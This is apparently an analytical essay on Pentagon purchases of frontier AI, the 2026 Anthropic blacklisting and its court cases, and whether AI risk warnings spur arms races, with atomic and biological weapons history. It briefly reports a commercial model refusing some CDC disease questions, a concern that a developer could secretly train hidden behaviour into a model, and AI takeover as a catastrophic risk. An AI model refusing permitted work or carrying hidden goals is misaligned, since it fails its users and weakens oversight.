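On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced awards to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, each worth up to $200 million. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the four would develop "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, for important national security missions that the Pentagon did not specify. At the time, the armed services were using generative AI for tasks such as technical support and finding files. Elon Musk's xAI received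 an award with the same maximum value as the others, although its chatbot, Grok, had just made a series of antisemitic comments and called itself "MechaHitler", and President Trump had been threatening to cancel Musk's government contracts.

The four ceilings add up to $800 million, but the department had committed only a small fraction of that. It had already announced OpenAI's award in June, and at signing it obligated just under $2 million of the $200 million ceiling, or 1 per cent.

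*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals, which The Intercept sued to obtain. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". These prototypes became the basis of the AI tools the department now runs on its classified networks. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who read the documents, was struck that they describe company engineers working "in lockstep" with the department on surveillance and targeting. A companion article in The Intercept reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for a model that would rarely refuse a request. Many of the pages are heavily redacted, and only one of the contracts for classified networks, OpenAI's,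 was public by September, so the documents are better evidence of what officials wanted than of what they received.

Most people in the department have encountered generative AI through GenAI.mil, a portal that opened in December 2025 for more than three million service members, civilians and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini. Officials promised that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow soon, but ChatGPT and Grok were added only on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), and Claude never was. The department's announcement of ChatGPT focused on planning, policy, logistics and administration, and a person familiar with OpenAI's work cited filling out travel forms as an example. These uses are very different from the missions in the 2025 announcement, but the portal handles only unclassified work, and the more military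 uses are on other networks.

### The two limits

Claude is missing from the portal because of a dispute over two sentences in a contract. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin reconstructed the dispute from emails and sworn statements. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military users allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations with Claude. The policy had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision.

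In the autumn of 2025, during talks about GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. From December until early March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

On weapons, Amodei said that Claude could not yet do this job reliably and that a mistake would kill people. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing from data brokers. Analysts reading those records by hand could learn only so much, but a model could combine them into a profile of nearly everybody without breaking any law. An "all lawful uses" clause would permit this. Anthropic also told the court that giving way would betray its founding purpose.

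Congress, the courts and the military's own rules already limit what the armed forces may do, and Pentagon officials did not think a supplier should add limits of its own. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered "any lawful use" language into every AI contract, under a heading that contrasted "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". Michael also said under oath that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call Anthropic in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. If that is what they meant, the arrangement would be unworkable in an emergency, because an officer who sees a missile coming has no time to call a supplier. The department also had a small example of Claude obstructing government work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version, which refused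 some of the agency's questions about disease until Anthropic learned of the problem and fixed it.

Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, gives a more careful version of the department's argument. Thayer says a company is free to criticise the government and turn down its business, but a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential system leaves commanders unsure what they will be able to do. That seems a good reason to buy from someone else. Few militaries would buy aircraft from a maker that wanted a say in which targets the planes attacked. But Anthropic had no such say in practice. Its limits were contract terms, and it could neither see how the military used the model nor enforce the limits technically. The department had worked under the same terms for two years without calling them a danger,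 and Amodei had offered several times to help it move to another supplier.

### The blacklisting and the two courts

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February 2026. Hegseth called Anthropic's worries "understandable" and said Claude had "exquisite capabilities", but added that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until five o'clock on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers national security, which could bar it from defence work. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

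As Lin observed, the two threats contradict each other, because a company that is too dangerous to buy from can hardly also be essential. They make more sense as bargaining tactics. The second threat also treats a commercial chatbot as a strategic asset, a technology that a state believes it cannot leave to the market because national security depends on it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to comply, and called the company's staff "Leftwing nut jobs". About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Hours after that, OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*).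 OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, though the company accepted the "lawful" wording. Amodei told Anthropic's staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater".

The formal determination was dated 3 March. Michael's four-page memo supporting it described Claude as a "black box" in the hands of a hostile party, which might disable the model or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that Anthropic had been hostile in the press and that an executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter declaring it a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

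Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. The case before Lin, in California, concerned a 2010 law that Congress had written with sabotage by an adversary in mind. The government's technical argument failed there. Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, that an installed model does not change by itself, and that the department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before using it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model of its kind, but argued that Anthropic could not be trusted because it might secretly train its own moral views into a future model. This worry is reasonable, since testing cannot prove that a large model has no hidden behaviour, but it applies equally to the models the Pentagon bought instead. Lin also pointed out that Anthropic could not have removed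 it by signing the contract.

Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond, and had misread the law. She also wrote that no one disputed the Department's freedom to choose another supplier, and that she objected to the measures that went beyond that.

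The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on a 2018 procurement law. In April, with the country at war with Iran, it declined to suspend the ban while the case went on. It weighed the military's wartime needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". At a hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted that courts could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). On 25 September they upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in Claude's continued use. They reasoned that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable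 in operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The judges disagreed, in effect, about what "risk" means. Hegseth had a fair case if it includes any chance that a supplier's terms will interfere at a critical moment, but almost none if it means a saboteur in the supply chain, which is how Lin and Henderson read the two laws. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the broad reading leaves other contractors unsure what might count against them.

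In securitization theory, Hegseth's post of 27 February was a securitizing move against a supplier, because he named a threat to soldiers' lives and called for an exceptional measure. The federal agencies accepted it at once, some within hours, and the courts split. Floyd's comparison of alarm with action counts against Hegseth here. Officials who really feared sabotage would not have kept the suspect model running for months in wartime, or pressed to finish a contract with its maker. By the spring they were also working out how to use Mythos against cyberattacks, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported on the day of the hearing. Some of this has an innocent explanation, because removing a system in the middle of a war is also dangerous, but the email of 4 March is harder to explain that way.

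Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems under the 2018 law, but Lin's judgment blocks the government-wide ban and the order to contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic.

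### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon had trouble doing without Claude after banning it. The Wall Street Journal reported that American commanders used Claude in the strikes on Iran that began the day after Trump's order. Palantir had built it into the Maven Smart System, where it sorted and analysed intelligence. The department's chief information officer gave all its branches 180 days, until the beginning of September, to remove Anthropic's products. On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's products (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Claude altogether by 5 October, according to a BBC report summarized in a Korean news story (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). It had originally meant to finish by the end of August.

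The seven-month delay shows that Claude was useful and deeply embedded, but not that it was too good to give up, as critics of the ban often argued. Michael admitted that the Pentagon had relied on a single model, which he called a mistake whichever company had made it. People who have one tool keep using it whether or not it is the best, and Trump's own order had allowed six months. Seven months is also not very long to replace software that ran through classified networks during a war. The replacement also shows that other companies' models could take Claude's place, which is awkward for any developer who tells the government that the nation's security depends on its particular product.

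Better evidence would come from people who had tried several models and could choose among them. Michael said that soldiers on Maven liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He may be right, since the leading model changes every few months, but he also wrote the memo that got Claude banned, which gave him a reason to favor its replacement. One official told Vincent the opposite. This official pays for Claude at home and can use it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. But the official's complaint was that GenAI.mil cannot connect to other software, work inside an email inbox or build agents, so Claude would probably have disappointed too if the Pentagon had put it behind the same restrictions.

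### What the purchases followed

The evidence favours the explanation that the military buys what it has seen working over the explanation that developers' claims drive its spending. If claims drove spending, money should arrive before anyone has a working system, and for the most part it did not. Maven came after several years of public progress in image recognition. Claude reached defence users in 2024, well after ChatGPT had let the public see what such programs could do. Hegseth praised Claude's capabilities in the same meeting in which he threatened Anthropic, when he had good reason to play them down. Anthropic told the court that, apart from the dispute over limits, its government customers had given only positive feedback on the model's performance.

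The July 2025 awards fit that explanation less well. Companies had been promoting AI agents heavily for about a year, but the services were mostly using generative AI to find files, and the announcement was about agents for warfighting and intelligence. Officials were paying to find out whether the companies' claims about agents were true. That is a sensible way to spend a small sum, and prototype agreements exist for it, but it means the claims came before the evidence. Interest in the technology seems to have followed demonstrations, while the ambitions written into the contracts went beyond what had been demonstrated.

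The size of the awards does not seem to have depended on how dramatic a company's claims were. All four companies got the same contract ceiling, although Anthropic warned about AI more than the others and predicted the most for it, while Google had mainly wanted the government not to interfere on copyright and exports. The office that made the awards apparently wanted to try everyone's models and avoid depending on one supplier, but it may also have set equal ceilings because they were the easiest to write into four contracts.

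China's role is harder to judge. Officials often invoke adversaries, and at the relaunch of GenAI.mil in August 2026 one promised to deploy AI "faster than our adversaries can adapt". The nearest Chinese advance before the 2025 awards was DeepSeek's success that January, and six months is a plausible time for a procurement office to react. But OpenAI was citing DeepSeek to the White House during those months, so we can't tell from the timing whether the awards were a response to China's progress or to a developer's claims about it. Both explanations fit Maven less well, because the problem there was a backlog of video.

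The sequence from claim to purchase also assumes that the developer wants to sell. Before 2024, OpenAI's policy forbade military use. Purchases of frontier models rose in 2024 and 2025, when the models became good and the companies changed their minds about military sales. The contract dates alone don't show which change mattered more.

In the 2026 dispute, officials could not accept a risk warning that came with a contract clause. Amodei had published pages about AI-enabled totalitarianism in January, and the government put his essay into the official record of the case, but the essay did not make officials want Claude less. A developer who says that AI may be the most serious national security threat in a century asks nothing of a defence ministry and perhaps helps it to get money, whereas one who says that its model is not good enough to fire a weapon by itself is asking the ministry to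 give up a use of that model.

### Signs of disappointment

In the 1970s, DARPA's managers decided that their speech programme had failed partly because nobody had agreed in advance how to test it. The same gap now makes it hard to judge generative AI in the Pentagon. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, found that the department had no common guidance on buying AI. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees the operational testing of weapons to fewer than 50 people, about half its former size. That leaves fewer people to report any failings in the new systems, so the lack of damning official reports in 2026 is weak evidence that they are working well.

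Maven has the longest record, and its results are mixed. In early 2024, seven years after the project began, Bloomberg reported Army figures showing that people correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time and less than 30 per cent in snow. A Georgetown University study the same year found that an Army corps using the Maven Smart System could handle targets about as efficiently as the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, with roughly 20 people instead of 2,000. Maven could be useful despite its errors because most of the gain came from putting scattered information in one place and passing it along quickly, and people could check the algorithm's guesses.

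The department counted more than a million GenAI.mil users within about two months of the launch, roughly a third of everyone with access. That figure includes people who logged in only once and some who had little choice. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring a product into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once. The rule is a reasonable way to force people to learn, but it makes usage a poor measure of whether the tool helps. The official who privately paid for Claude urged the department to "not oversell where we are". In July the portal's task force was teaching sailors in Hawaii how to build agents, so some users evidently had tools that this official lacked.

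These complaints are about slow delivery and government computers. Nobody quoted in these reports thinks the models do not work, whereas sponsors in the 1960s concluded that machine translation did not. The 2025 awards resemble the old pattern more closely in one respect. The Pentagon asked for agents to help fight wars, but the public signs of success so far are travel forms and faster paperwork. Results on classified networks are not public, and if they are poor, outsiders may not learn of it for years.

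### Who pays, then and now

A disappointed military sponsor could once badly damage AI research. Many AI laboratories depended on DARPA's money for decades and had no comparable source of funding. The table compares the 2025 awards with the companies' sales at about that time. It assumes that the Pentagon spends the full $200 million ceiling of each award within one year, which exaggerates the Pentagon's importance to the companies.

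| Company | Annual sales around the time of the award | Ceiling as a share of one year's sales |
|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | $350 billion (2024) | 0.06% |
| OpenAI | About $10 billion | 2% |
| Anthropic | About $5 billion | 4% |
| xAI | About $0.5 billion (expected for 2025) | 40% |

Losing the contract would barely affect three of the four companies. It would matter more to xAI, though xAI was spending far more than it earned, and Musk and its investors were covering the difference. In those decades DARPA paid researchers to build things that did not exist, and bore the loss when they failed. Now investors fund the research and the military pays to use the result, so if a laboratory promises a model that never arrives, its shareholders lose far more than the Defense Department does.

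Most of the Pentagon's other AI money does not go to developers of frontier models. Its budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI, of which more than $9 billion was for drones and other uncrewed aircraft. The firms that depend on this spending are in a position more like that of the laboratories that once relied on DARPA. Palantir earned about $1.2 billion of its $2.9 billion in 2024 sales from the US government. If the Pentagon lost faith in AI, it could badly hurt companies like Palantir without much affecting the development of frontier models.

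The dispute with Anthropic comes close to testing this point, because the Pentagon did cut off a leading laboratory, and the company kept growing. But Lin's injunction protected it from the worst, and the losses it had feared were much larger than the contract. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. More than a hundred business customers had written to ask what the designation meant for them, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had switched to a competitor for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The government's power over Anthropic came almost entirely from its ability to frighten other customers, rather than from its own purchases.

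A new AI winter would therefore have to start with businesses and investors. If companies decided these models were not worth the price, or if lenders stopped financing data centres, research would shrink whatever the Pentagon thought. The military would then be affected as a customer. It has spent the past year making sure that it never again depends on one model, but all of the replacements come from companies that need continued funding from the same investors.

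## Do warnings attract states? The argument, and the cases of atomic and biological weapons

The Pentagon has mostly bought AI that it had already seen working. Some critics of the industry worry about a less direct effect, in which a warning makes a government want a technology that nobody was trying to sell it. In a 2011 paper on information hazards, Bostrom called this an attention hazard, the danger that pointing to a harmful possibility leads others to pursue it. This can happen even when the facts are public, because people who want to do harm have countless methods to choose from, and a warning can help them identify one worth pursuing.

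In the case of AI, the argument begins with a developer saying that its technology could kill people on a huge scale. Officials infer that the technology must be very powerful and that an army could use it. They expect rival governments to have heard the same warning and drawn the same conclusion. The danger the developer described now worries them less than a rival having the technology when they don't, so they fund it or take control of it. Rivals see this and do the same. This happens only if officials believe the developer about AI's power and worry much less about whether anyone can control it.

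### How a warning can make a technology strategic

Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, tried to say precisely when a state should treat a technology as a strategic asset. They proposed a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the technology's economic or military usefulness. Externality covers the costs and benefits that fall on people other than the firm or military service making the decisions. That firm or service will therefore give the technology too little attention. Nationalization here means the degree to which those effects on others help one nation at another's expense, not governments taking over companies.

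Because the three factors multiply, a technology that scores near zero on any one of them is not strategic. Infantry platoons need machine guns, but most countries can easily make or buy them, so no head of government has to think about them. Even nuclear weapons may score low once a state gives them all the attention they need. Every country depends on the ozone layer and no company has a reason to protect it, but losing it would hurt everyone, so it gives no country an advantage.

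If a developer says that its AI would be catastrophic in the wrong hands, the claim raises both the technology's importance and its externality. The externality rises because the company would bear only a small part of the harm if spies stole the model and used it to attack a power grid, so it probably spends too little on guarding the model. Nationalization rises too, since the wrong hands are usually a rival's and the harm falls on one side. If the developer says instead that AI could escape everyone's control, importance and externality still rise, but nationalization does not, because the loss would be shared, as with the ozone layer. By this reasoning, warnings about a rival's misuse should lead states to get involved, and warnings about loss of control should push them towards cooperation.

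Ding and Dafoe were advising officials on how to reason, though, and the history they recount suggests that officials often reason differently. In the late 1980s, when Americans feared Japan's technology, government bodies and industry groups published dozens of lists of critical technologies. Most of these lists rated how useful a technology was, with little attention to whether it needed the state's help. One official measure showed a $17 billion American trade deficit in high-tech industries between 1985 and 1988, but it included goods such as scales and cash registers. Counting only high-tech products gave a surplus of $3.5 billion. If today's officials also look mainly at importance, any warning that makes AI sound powerful will make it look more strategic to them, including a warning that nobody could control it.

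### Marketing, distraction and attention hazard

In June 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. According to the passage reprinted by the AI Now Institute, the spectre of an all-powerful machine "fuels competition between nations", which suits technology firms because it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulation. The editorial also objected that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The passage combines three charges that each need different evidence: that warnings are good marketing, that they distract people from other problems, and that they start races.

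Ryan Calo, a law professor, thought that most signers of the extinction statement were sincere, but he wrote in Undark that "doomsaying is great marketing" because it persuades people that AI has enormous potential. James Lewis, in CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, also thought that companies used talk of the apocalypse to get attention. Calo wanted stronger rules for AI, while Lewis feared that exaggerated alarm would lead to rules that stifle the economy.

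The best evidence of someone using fear to sell to a government involves fear of a rival country rather than of AI itself. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that his company would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the boom in AI investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the paper points out that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about extinction.

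Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated decisions, argues that AI executives distract from present harms by talking about future ones. He writes that this makes bias and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the companies that make AI can control it. He considers the strategy new. Tobacco executives met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research, and most industries later copied them. Even the nuclear power industry, he writes, always played down its catastrophes. He adds that Elon Musk and other AI executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 and that none of them kept to it. He also notes that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement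 that September and then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written for themselves.

This is weaker evidence of a strategy than it looks. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the March letter, and Kayser-Bril himself doubts that executives ever met to plan anything. The European Union later passed its AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of the most powerful models. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills against deepfakes but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk. The survey experiments described earlier also found no consistent sign of distraction, though they tested individual readers, not parliaments.

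The attention hazard can arise even when nobody is insincere or neglects anything, and it is worst when the warning is true and comes from someone with a good reputation. It also conflicts with the charge that the warnings are marketing, at least where governments are concerned. If officials take the warnings for advertising, as the intelligence official did in 2017, they will not start a weapons programme because of them. A critic can consistently hold that both investors and generals believe the hype, but not that everyone recognises it as hype and that it is starting an arms race.

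People who take AI's dangers seriously have worried about this as much as sceptics have. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that the language of a race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and they looked for language that would encourage cooperation. They criticized race framing, not risk warnings. Ó hÉigeartaigh has since called the race for a decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could come true because people believe it. In a small example reported by Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai said that the American AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures.

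### The case for warning anyway

Governments can see what AI does without anyone's warnings, because they employ scientists and spies and the leading models are on public sale. When people asked Otto Frisch why he had not kept quiet about the atomic bomb in 1940, he similarly replied that the idea was fairly obvious and some German had probably had it too. If so, a warning adds little to what a state already knows. But states know of many possible weapons and fund only a few, so a warning could still affect which ones they choose.

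Staying silent would also keep the public ignorant while insiders and governments knew. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied to the *Nature* editorial by comparing the harm of heeding a false warning with the harm of ignoring a true one. Hospitals test many healthy people with mild chest pain because sending home one person with a heart attack is far worse. In 1986 managers overruled the engineers who had warned that cold weather would damage the seals on the space shuttle Challenger, and seven people died. NASA's management had put the risk of disaster at 1 in 100,000 launches, while its engineers had put it at about 1 in 100. Price and Connelly argue that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. They did not think *Nature* could be certain enough about AI to ignore its risks.

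*Nature* could not easily dismiss the people giving the warning as salesmen, either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that many of the experts who signed the extinction statement were independent of industry. All of this is a good reason to listen to warnings. It is less clearly a reason to make them in public, because public warnings about AI might make an arms race more likely, which warnings about the shuttle did not.

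The most hopeful reply is that fear can lead governments to hold back together. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advanced AI carries several independent catastrophic risks, including takeover by a misaligned system and misuse of an obedient one. Solving the technical problem of control removes only the risk of takeover, so a state that wins the race and keeps control of its AI still faces the others. Racing also raises all of these risks, because it means giving safety a lower priority. Officials who understand this better should be less willing to race.

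*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to explain why states may race to build a technology even when it could be catastrophic for all of them. In a simplified version, a state gains 10 if it builds the technology first and loses 10 if its rival does. Whichever state builds it, there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses 200, an expected loss of 40 each.

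| Outcome | Expected result for the state |
|---|---|
| It builds first | 10 − 40 = −30 |
| The rival builds first | −10 − 40 = −50 |
| Nobody builds | 0 |

If the state is sure that somebody will build the technology, it compares −30 with −50 and races. The catastrophe counts equally in both outcomes, so doubling its size would not change the choice. If the state thinks that both sides might hold back, it compares −30 with 0 and prefers restraint, and a worse catastrophe makes restraint more attractive. On this account, a warning can support an agreement that states already consider possible, but it can't by itself convince a state that its rival will stop.

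### The atomic bomb

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, when nobody knew of a material that would sustain one. He quickly saw that it could make a bomb, and he gave his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. In December 1938, the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms split, or fission, when neutrons strike them. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer independently saw the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of the news.

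Szilard asked his colleagues not to publish. Fermi eventually agreed, but Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and on 22 April 1939 they reported in *Nature* that fission releases enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting about fission, and the war office set up a project. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarizes a study of Szilard that Katja Grace did for the institute, says that the French paper caused several powers to start weapons programmes. Those powers were responding to a measurement published by scientists who wanted the credit, not to a warning. Three groups had the basic idea within days of one another, so withholding the French paper would probably have delayed the programmes by months at most.

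Szilard had more success keeping narrower secrets. He delayed a paper on what is now called plutonium, and he persuaded Fermi to withhold a finding that graphite works well in a reactor. German physicists had mismeasured graphite's properties, so they relied on heavy water, which was scarce and easy to sabotage. But Soviet physicists published accurate figures for graphite in a prominent journal, and the Germans apparently did not notice, so they might have missed Fermi's paper too. MIRI concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, although the project fell so far behind for other reasons that the delay may not have mattered.

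Szilard also warned his own side. He persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939, saying that Germany might be working on a bomb. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* repeats the usual view that the letter eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Ord and MIRI give it much less credit. Roosevelt set up a committee that was badly run and short of money. The government spent only about $15 million over the next three years, and more than a hundred times as much in the three after that. Without the letter, the American programme would probably have looked much the same by 1942.

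A memorandum by Frisch and his fellow refugee Rudolf Peierls mattered far more. In 1939 a French physicist had estimated that a bomb would need many tons of uranium, too much for any aircraft to carry. Early in 1940, in Britain, Frisch and Peierls calculated that a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235, a rare isotope, would need "something like a pound or two". They secretly sent the British government this estimate and warned that no shelter would protect people from such a weapon. The best reply to a German bomb, they wrote, was to threaten Germany with a similar one, though the weapon would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. The government acted on the estimate and on the idea of a counter-threat.

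Britain's MAUD committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. It made an optimistic claim about the cost, expecting a plant that could make ten bombs a year to cost $20 million. The American plants cost more than forty times that. The head of the uranium committee in Washington received a copy of the report but filed it away without showing it to the scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British programme, flew over to find out why nobody had replied. He and the American physicist Ernest Lawrence then pressed the case until the US government committed itself fully.

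Without Frisch and Peierls, somebody would surely have found the same answer eventually. But the American programme had not thought of their method in two years, the Germans apparently never did, and only the Soviet physicists are known to have worked it out for themselves. The first bomb fell on 6 August 1945, nine days before Japan announced its surrender. If the bomb had been delayed by even a few months, the war would probably have ended without one. Their warning therefore seems to have greatly hastened the bomb's arrival, though it had little effect on whether the bomb would ever exist. It worked because it came with a calculation, reached a government at war, and named an enemy who might build the bomb first.

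The fear of a German bomb was reasonable at the time, but it outlasted the threat. According to an article on the Federation of American Scientists site, British atomic scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb. They made no great effort to tell the Americans, who did not accept what they did say. The Manhattan Project continued at full speed. Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing".

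### What the silence revealed

Secrecy also drew attention. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing new papers on nuclear physics, and he concluded that the Americans must be building a bomb. Ord dates the discovery to 1940, but Flerov wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942. Reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books in 1995, Peierls doubted that the letter alone would have made a difference. By the time Flerov wrote, Soviet intelligence had obtained the MAUD findings from John Cairncross, a British official spying for Moscow. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies* also credits intelligence reports with the Kremlin's new interest.

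Even then Stalin gave the bomb few resources. The programme had about 20 scientists in 1943, and he ordered a crash effort only after Hiroshima. Without Flerov, the Soviet Union would very likely still have had its bomb around August 1949, when it first tested one. His inference still matters to anyone who wants AI developers to keep quiet, because silence hides little from an expert who knows which papers should have appeared. But Flerov could persuade neither his colleagues nor the officials he approached, and Stalin acted after he received stolen documents.

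### Warnings that asked for restraint

By 1944 some of the scientists were warning about the bomb itself. Niels Bohr hoped to avoid an arms race by telling the Soviet Union about it before anyone used it. He persuaded Roosevelt, who sent him on to Churchill, but Churchill rejected the idea. In June 1945 a committee of scientists in Chicago under James Franck, which included Szilard, reported that the United States could not keep its monopoly for long. The committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control, and proposed first demonstrating the bomb to the world in a desert or on a barren island. An official panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi then reluctantly concluded that no demonstration would end the war. Szilard and 69 others signed a petition in July, but it never reached President Truman. General Leslie Groves, who ran the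 project, fired many of the signers.

These warnings changed almost nothing, although Franck's committee was right that the monopoly would be short. A government had listened when some of the same people warned about the same weapon in 1940, but they were then telling officials at war how to get it. By 1945 they were asking officials to give up a weapon that had cost about $2 billion, and James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Roosevelt had also decided early on to keep policy questions away from the scientists, and they had no official part in the decision by the time they agreed on what to say.

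The American government proposed international control in 1946, so the warnings had some effect after the war. Stalin suspected that the plan was a trick to make the American monopoly permanent, and Peierls says in his review that Stalin would have rejected it even on better terms.

### Biological weapons

Fear of an enemy started several biological weapons programmes, and that fear was sometimes unfounded. From 1937 Frederick Banting, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering insulin, warned the Canadian government that enemies might spread disease and urged it to prepare to retaliate in kind. Canada and Britain began research in 1940, and the United States followed in 1942. The British tested anthrax bombs on sheep on a Scottish island and made five million cattle cakes laced with anthrax, to drop on German pastures if Germany attacked first. After the war, Allied investigators found that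 Germany had made no serious effort to develop biological weapons, and that Hitler had forbidden work on offensive ones.

The Allies were right to worry about Japan, which killed thousands of Chinese people with plague and other diseases. Those attacks would probably have prompted American research even if nobody had worried about Germany. But the cattle cakes were meant only to counter a German threat that did not exist.

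Japan's programme also offers an unusually clear example of an attention hazard, in which someone takes a warning as a recommendation. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited the use of biological weapons in war. Shiro Ishii, the army doctor who founded the programme, reportedly told his superiors that the weapons must be effective, or diplomats would not have bothered to ban them. Ishii wanted to build up his own organisation and would no doubt have found another argument without the ban.

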